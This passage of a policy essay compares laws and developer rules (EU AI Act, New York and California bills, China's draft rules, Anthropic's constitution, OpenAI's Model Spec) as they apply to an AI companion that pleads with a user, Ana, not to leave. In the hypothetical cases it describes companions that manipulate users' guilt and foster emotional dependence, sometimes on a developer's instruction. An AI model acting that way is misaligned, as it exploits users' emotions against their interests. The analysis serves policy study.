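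If the company does check and finds that Ana is 30, neither law limits what her AI lover may say to her. The laws rely on her age, where the argument from consent relies on her agreement. The company doesn't have to tell her how it has tuned the character or ask whether she wants him to plead. New York's list also treats flattery and encouragement of self-harm alike. Under that law, a check showing that the user is an adult would allow both, although the state's 2025 law still requires a procedure for suicidal users.

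### Proposals aimed at dependence

On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes its rules for AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Companies would have to avoid designs that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, the systems could not reuse what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety required it.

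This test depends on what a design is likely to do, so a user's agreement can't satisfy it. It also applies to products that minors can access, including ones that adults use. If Ana's app admits teenagers and gives everyone the same characters, the company might have to change her AI lover too. It could avoid this by keeping minors out or giving them a separate version.

Roeingh doubts that anyone can apply the test reliably. A companion might remember that a child was lonely yesterday, say it missed them and promise to be there. Each message may be unobjectionable on its own, but the child could come to depend on the companion over several months, and companies would have to predict this before release. The article on design also doesn't expressly cover how companies train their models, even though training can make a chatbot agreeable and warm. Forgetting can also put a child at risk,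 because they may have mentioned suicidal thoughts the night before, so the proposal has a safety exception.

China's internet regulator took a different approach in its draft rules on humanlike AI services, published for comment in December 2025. Several of the rules would protect adults too. Companies could not design services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. After two hours of continuous use, a pop-up would suggest a break. Services offering emotional companionship would have to provide an easy way out, avoid obstructing users who wanted to leave, and stop promptly when a user asked to by button or keyword.

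Of the rules in these texts, the one about leaving comes closest to addressing Ana's problem. It's unclear whether a plea would count as obstruction, since she could still close the app. But if "goodnight" counted as a keyword for leaving, the lover couldn't reply. The draft made no exception for users who wanted a reply, so it would also have ruled out the setting that lets Ana agree to one plea. That seems stricter than necessary for an adult who has chosen that setting outside the story.

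### Anthropic's constitution

Developers' rules can govern more of a conversation than most laws do, because developers train their models to follow the rules. Companion apps that other companies build on these models inherit some of the rules, whatever the apps' owners would prefer.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which covers its general-access Claude models, applies its honesty rules only to sincere assertions. Roleplay that the user has set up does not count as lying, and neither does writing a persuasive essay on request. In case A, the lover may say that he will be lonely, because Ana wrote the quarrel and he says it to her character.

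Companies that build on Claude may give it another name and personality, but they may not have it deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. The word "sincerely" allows for Ana's android scene, but the model has to judge from what she writes whether she is asking sincerely, and it could judge wrongly.

The constitution treats manipulation separately from lying. Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency, and should appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Companies may limit what Claude does for users but may not direct it to act against their interests, for instance by exploiting their emotions. Claude should therefore refuse an instruction to plead with everyone who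 says goodbye, as in case C.

An adult can ask Claude for harsh criticism, or ask it to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about their troubles, as long as there are no signs of risk. Users can't waive the rule against manipulation in the same way. That makes case B hard, because Ana asked for jealousy but the plea comes after she has really said goodbye. If the plea is still part of the roleplay, it isn't a lie, but it could exploit a real person's guilt, and the rule against manipulation is not limited to sincere assertions. The most natural reading is that the lover may sound sorry but must let her go.

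The constitution's test for emotional reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude may give emotional support while helping the person find other sources of it, and should not try to maximise engagement or reliance. It should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friendship is good for them. This test is close to Buss's idea that people might accept some influence on reflection, and it has the same weakness as a substitute for consent, because it relies on a guess about what Ana would endorse when the company could simply ask her.

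### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI announced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An earlier announcement, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, explained that users and developers could override most of the guidelines but not the platform-level rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends this arrangement partly on grounds of human autonomy. It argues that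 if models followed or refused instructions according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging morality for everyone.

This gives a user's agreement more weight than most of the laws do. Ana can ask for a jealous lover, and faithfulness to her intent is a reason to play him well. However, the new version also has a section on considering context carefully, which explains how the model should use conversations and memories to judge what a person wants. In case B, Ana said goodnight a few seconds ago, several weeks after she asked for jealousy. A model that tries to work out what she wants now should let her leave. The value of human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, also supports letting her leave.

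In case C the instruction comes from the developer. Developers have more authority than users, so Ana's protection depends on the boundaries that OpenAI sets. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) had a section on respecting people's real-world ties, which discouraged replies that could foster isolation or emotional reliance. OpenAI placed it at the level that neither developers nor users can override. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A farewell to a character the user asked for is a difficult case that would need an example.

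Neither company's document guarantees anything to Ana. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI has added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, so it can find some of the failures. But it can revise its rules at any time, and a companion app can switch to a model whose developer has no such rules.

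### Applying the rules to Ana

The table assumes that Ana is an informed adult, and takes each rule in turn.

| Rule | Informs or forbids | Does her agreement make the conduct permissible? | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Forbids | Only in medical treatment; otherwise it is evidence | Allowed | Allowed unless significant harm is likely | Same as B, with less evidence for the company |
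| EU AI Act, Article 50, and SB 243's notice for adults | Informs | It isn't needed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| New York's 2025 reminders | Informs | It isn't needed | Allowed, with reminders | Allowed, with reminders | Allowed, with reminders |
| California's SB 1119 | Forbids for children, and for everyone if the company doesn't determine ages | No; her age decides | Unclear before an age check, allowed after | Forbidden before, allowed after | Forbidden before, allowed after |
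| New York's S9051B | Forbids until an age check | No; her age decides | Forbidden before, allowed after | Forbidden before, allowed after | Forbidden before, allowed after |
| Proposed EU KIDS Act | Forbids on products open to minors | No | Probably allowed | Doubtful on a shared product | Doubtful on a shared product |
| Anthropic's constitution | Forbids | For roleplay, but not for manipulation | Allowed | The lover should let her go | Forbidden |
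| OpenAI's Model Spec | Mostly defaults, with some fixed limits | Often, within OpenAI's limits | Allowed | Her goodnight should count for more than her old request | Depends on OpenAI's limits on developers |

It is unclear whether SB 1119 covers Case A, because the law forbids simulated romantic interest "in the child", and the lover in Ana's scene is interested in her character. New York's wording includes fictional characters, so that question does not arise there.

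### Labels that do too little, bans that do too much

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, an AI label made practically no difference to persuasion, whereas stating the chatbot's aim roughly halved its persuasive effect. The notices required by law mostly disclose only that the chatbot is an AI. Article 50 and SB 243 excuse companies from giving this notice to people who already know that, which makes sense for a rule against impersonation. But a company can comply fully and leave Ana, in case C, as ignorant of its purpose as she was before. Requiring companies to disclose their intent would make her consent better informed, and legislators could add this requirement without forbidding any character.

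Critics usually complain that the bans treat adults as children, and New York's law does treat people that way until they prove their age. An adult who wants a flattering companion has to pass an age check first, and some people won't want a record linking them to an app for AI lovers. The law reduces that risk by requiring companies to offer more than one method, including at least one that doesn't use government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. Companies must also delete the data immediately afterwards, unless another law requires them to keep it. The check is still a burden, but a smaller one than losing the companion, and adults who accept it keep all their choices.

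A better objection is that some of the bans are vague. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". New York's law also covers general chatbots, and business groups argued that it was too broad. The Business Council of New York State warns, in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, that it would in effect ban minors from increasingly essential tools. Telling a teenager that her essay is excellent might be flattery or an accurate judgement, and a cautious company may block both. A rule about goodbyes would be easier to follow, because a company can detect when a user says "goodnight" a second time, and an auditor can count how often that happens.

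For adults, the remaining protection comes largely from general consumer law, which forbids misleading customers. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it broke their consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults. A company in such a case can argue that its customers knew they were using an AI, and the states can reply that customers may know this and still be misled about what the product was doing to them.
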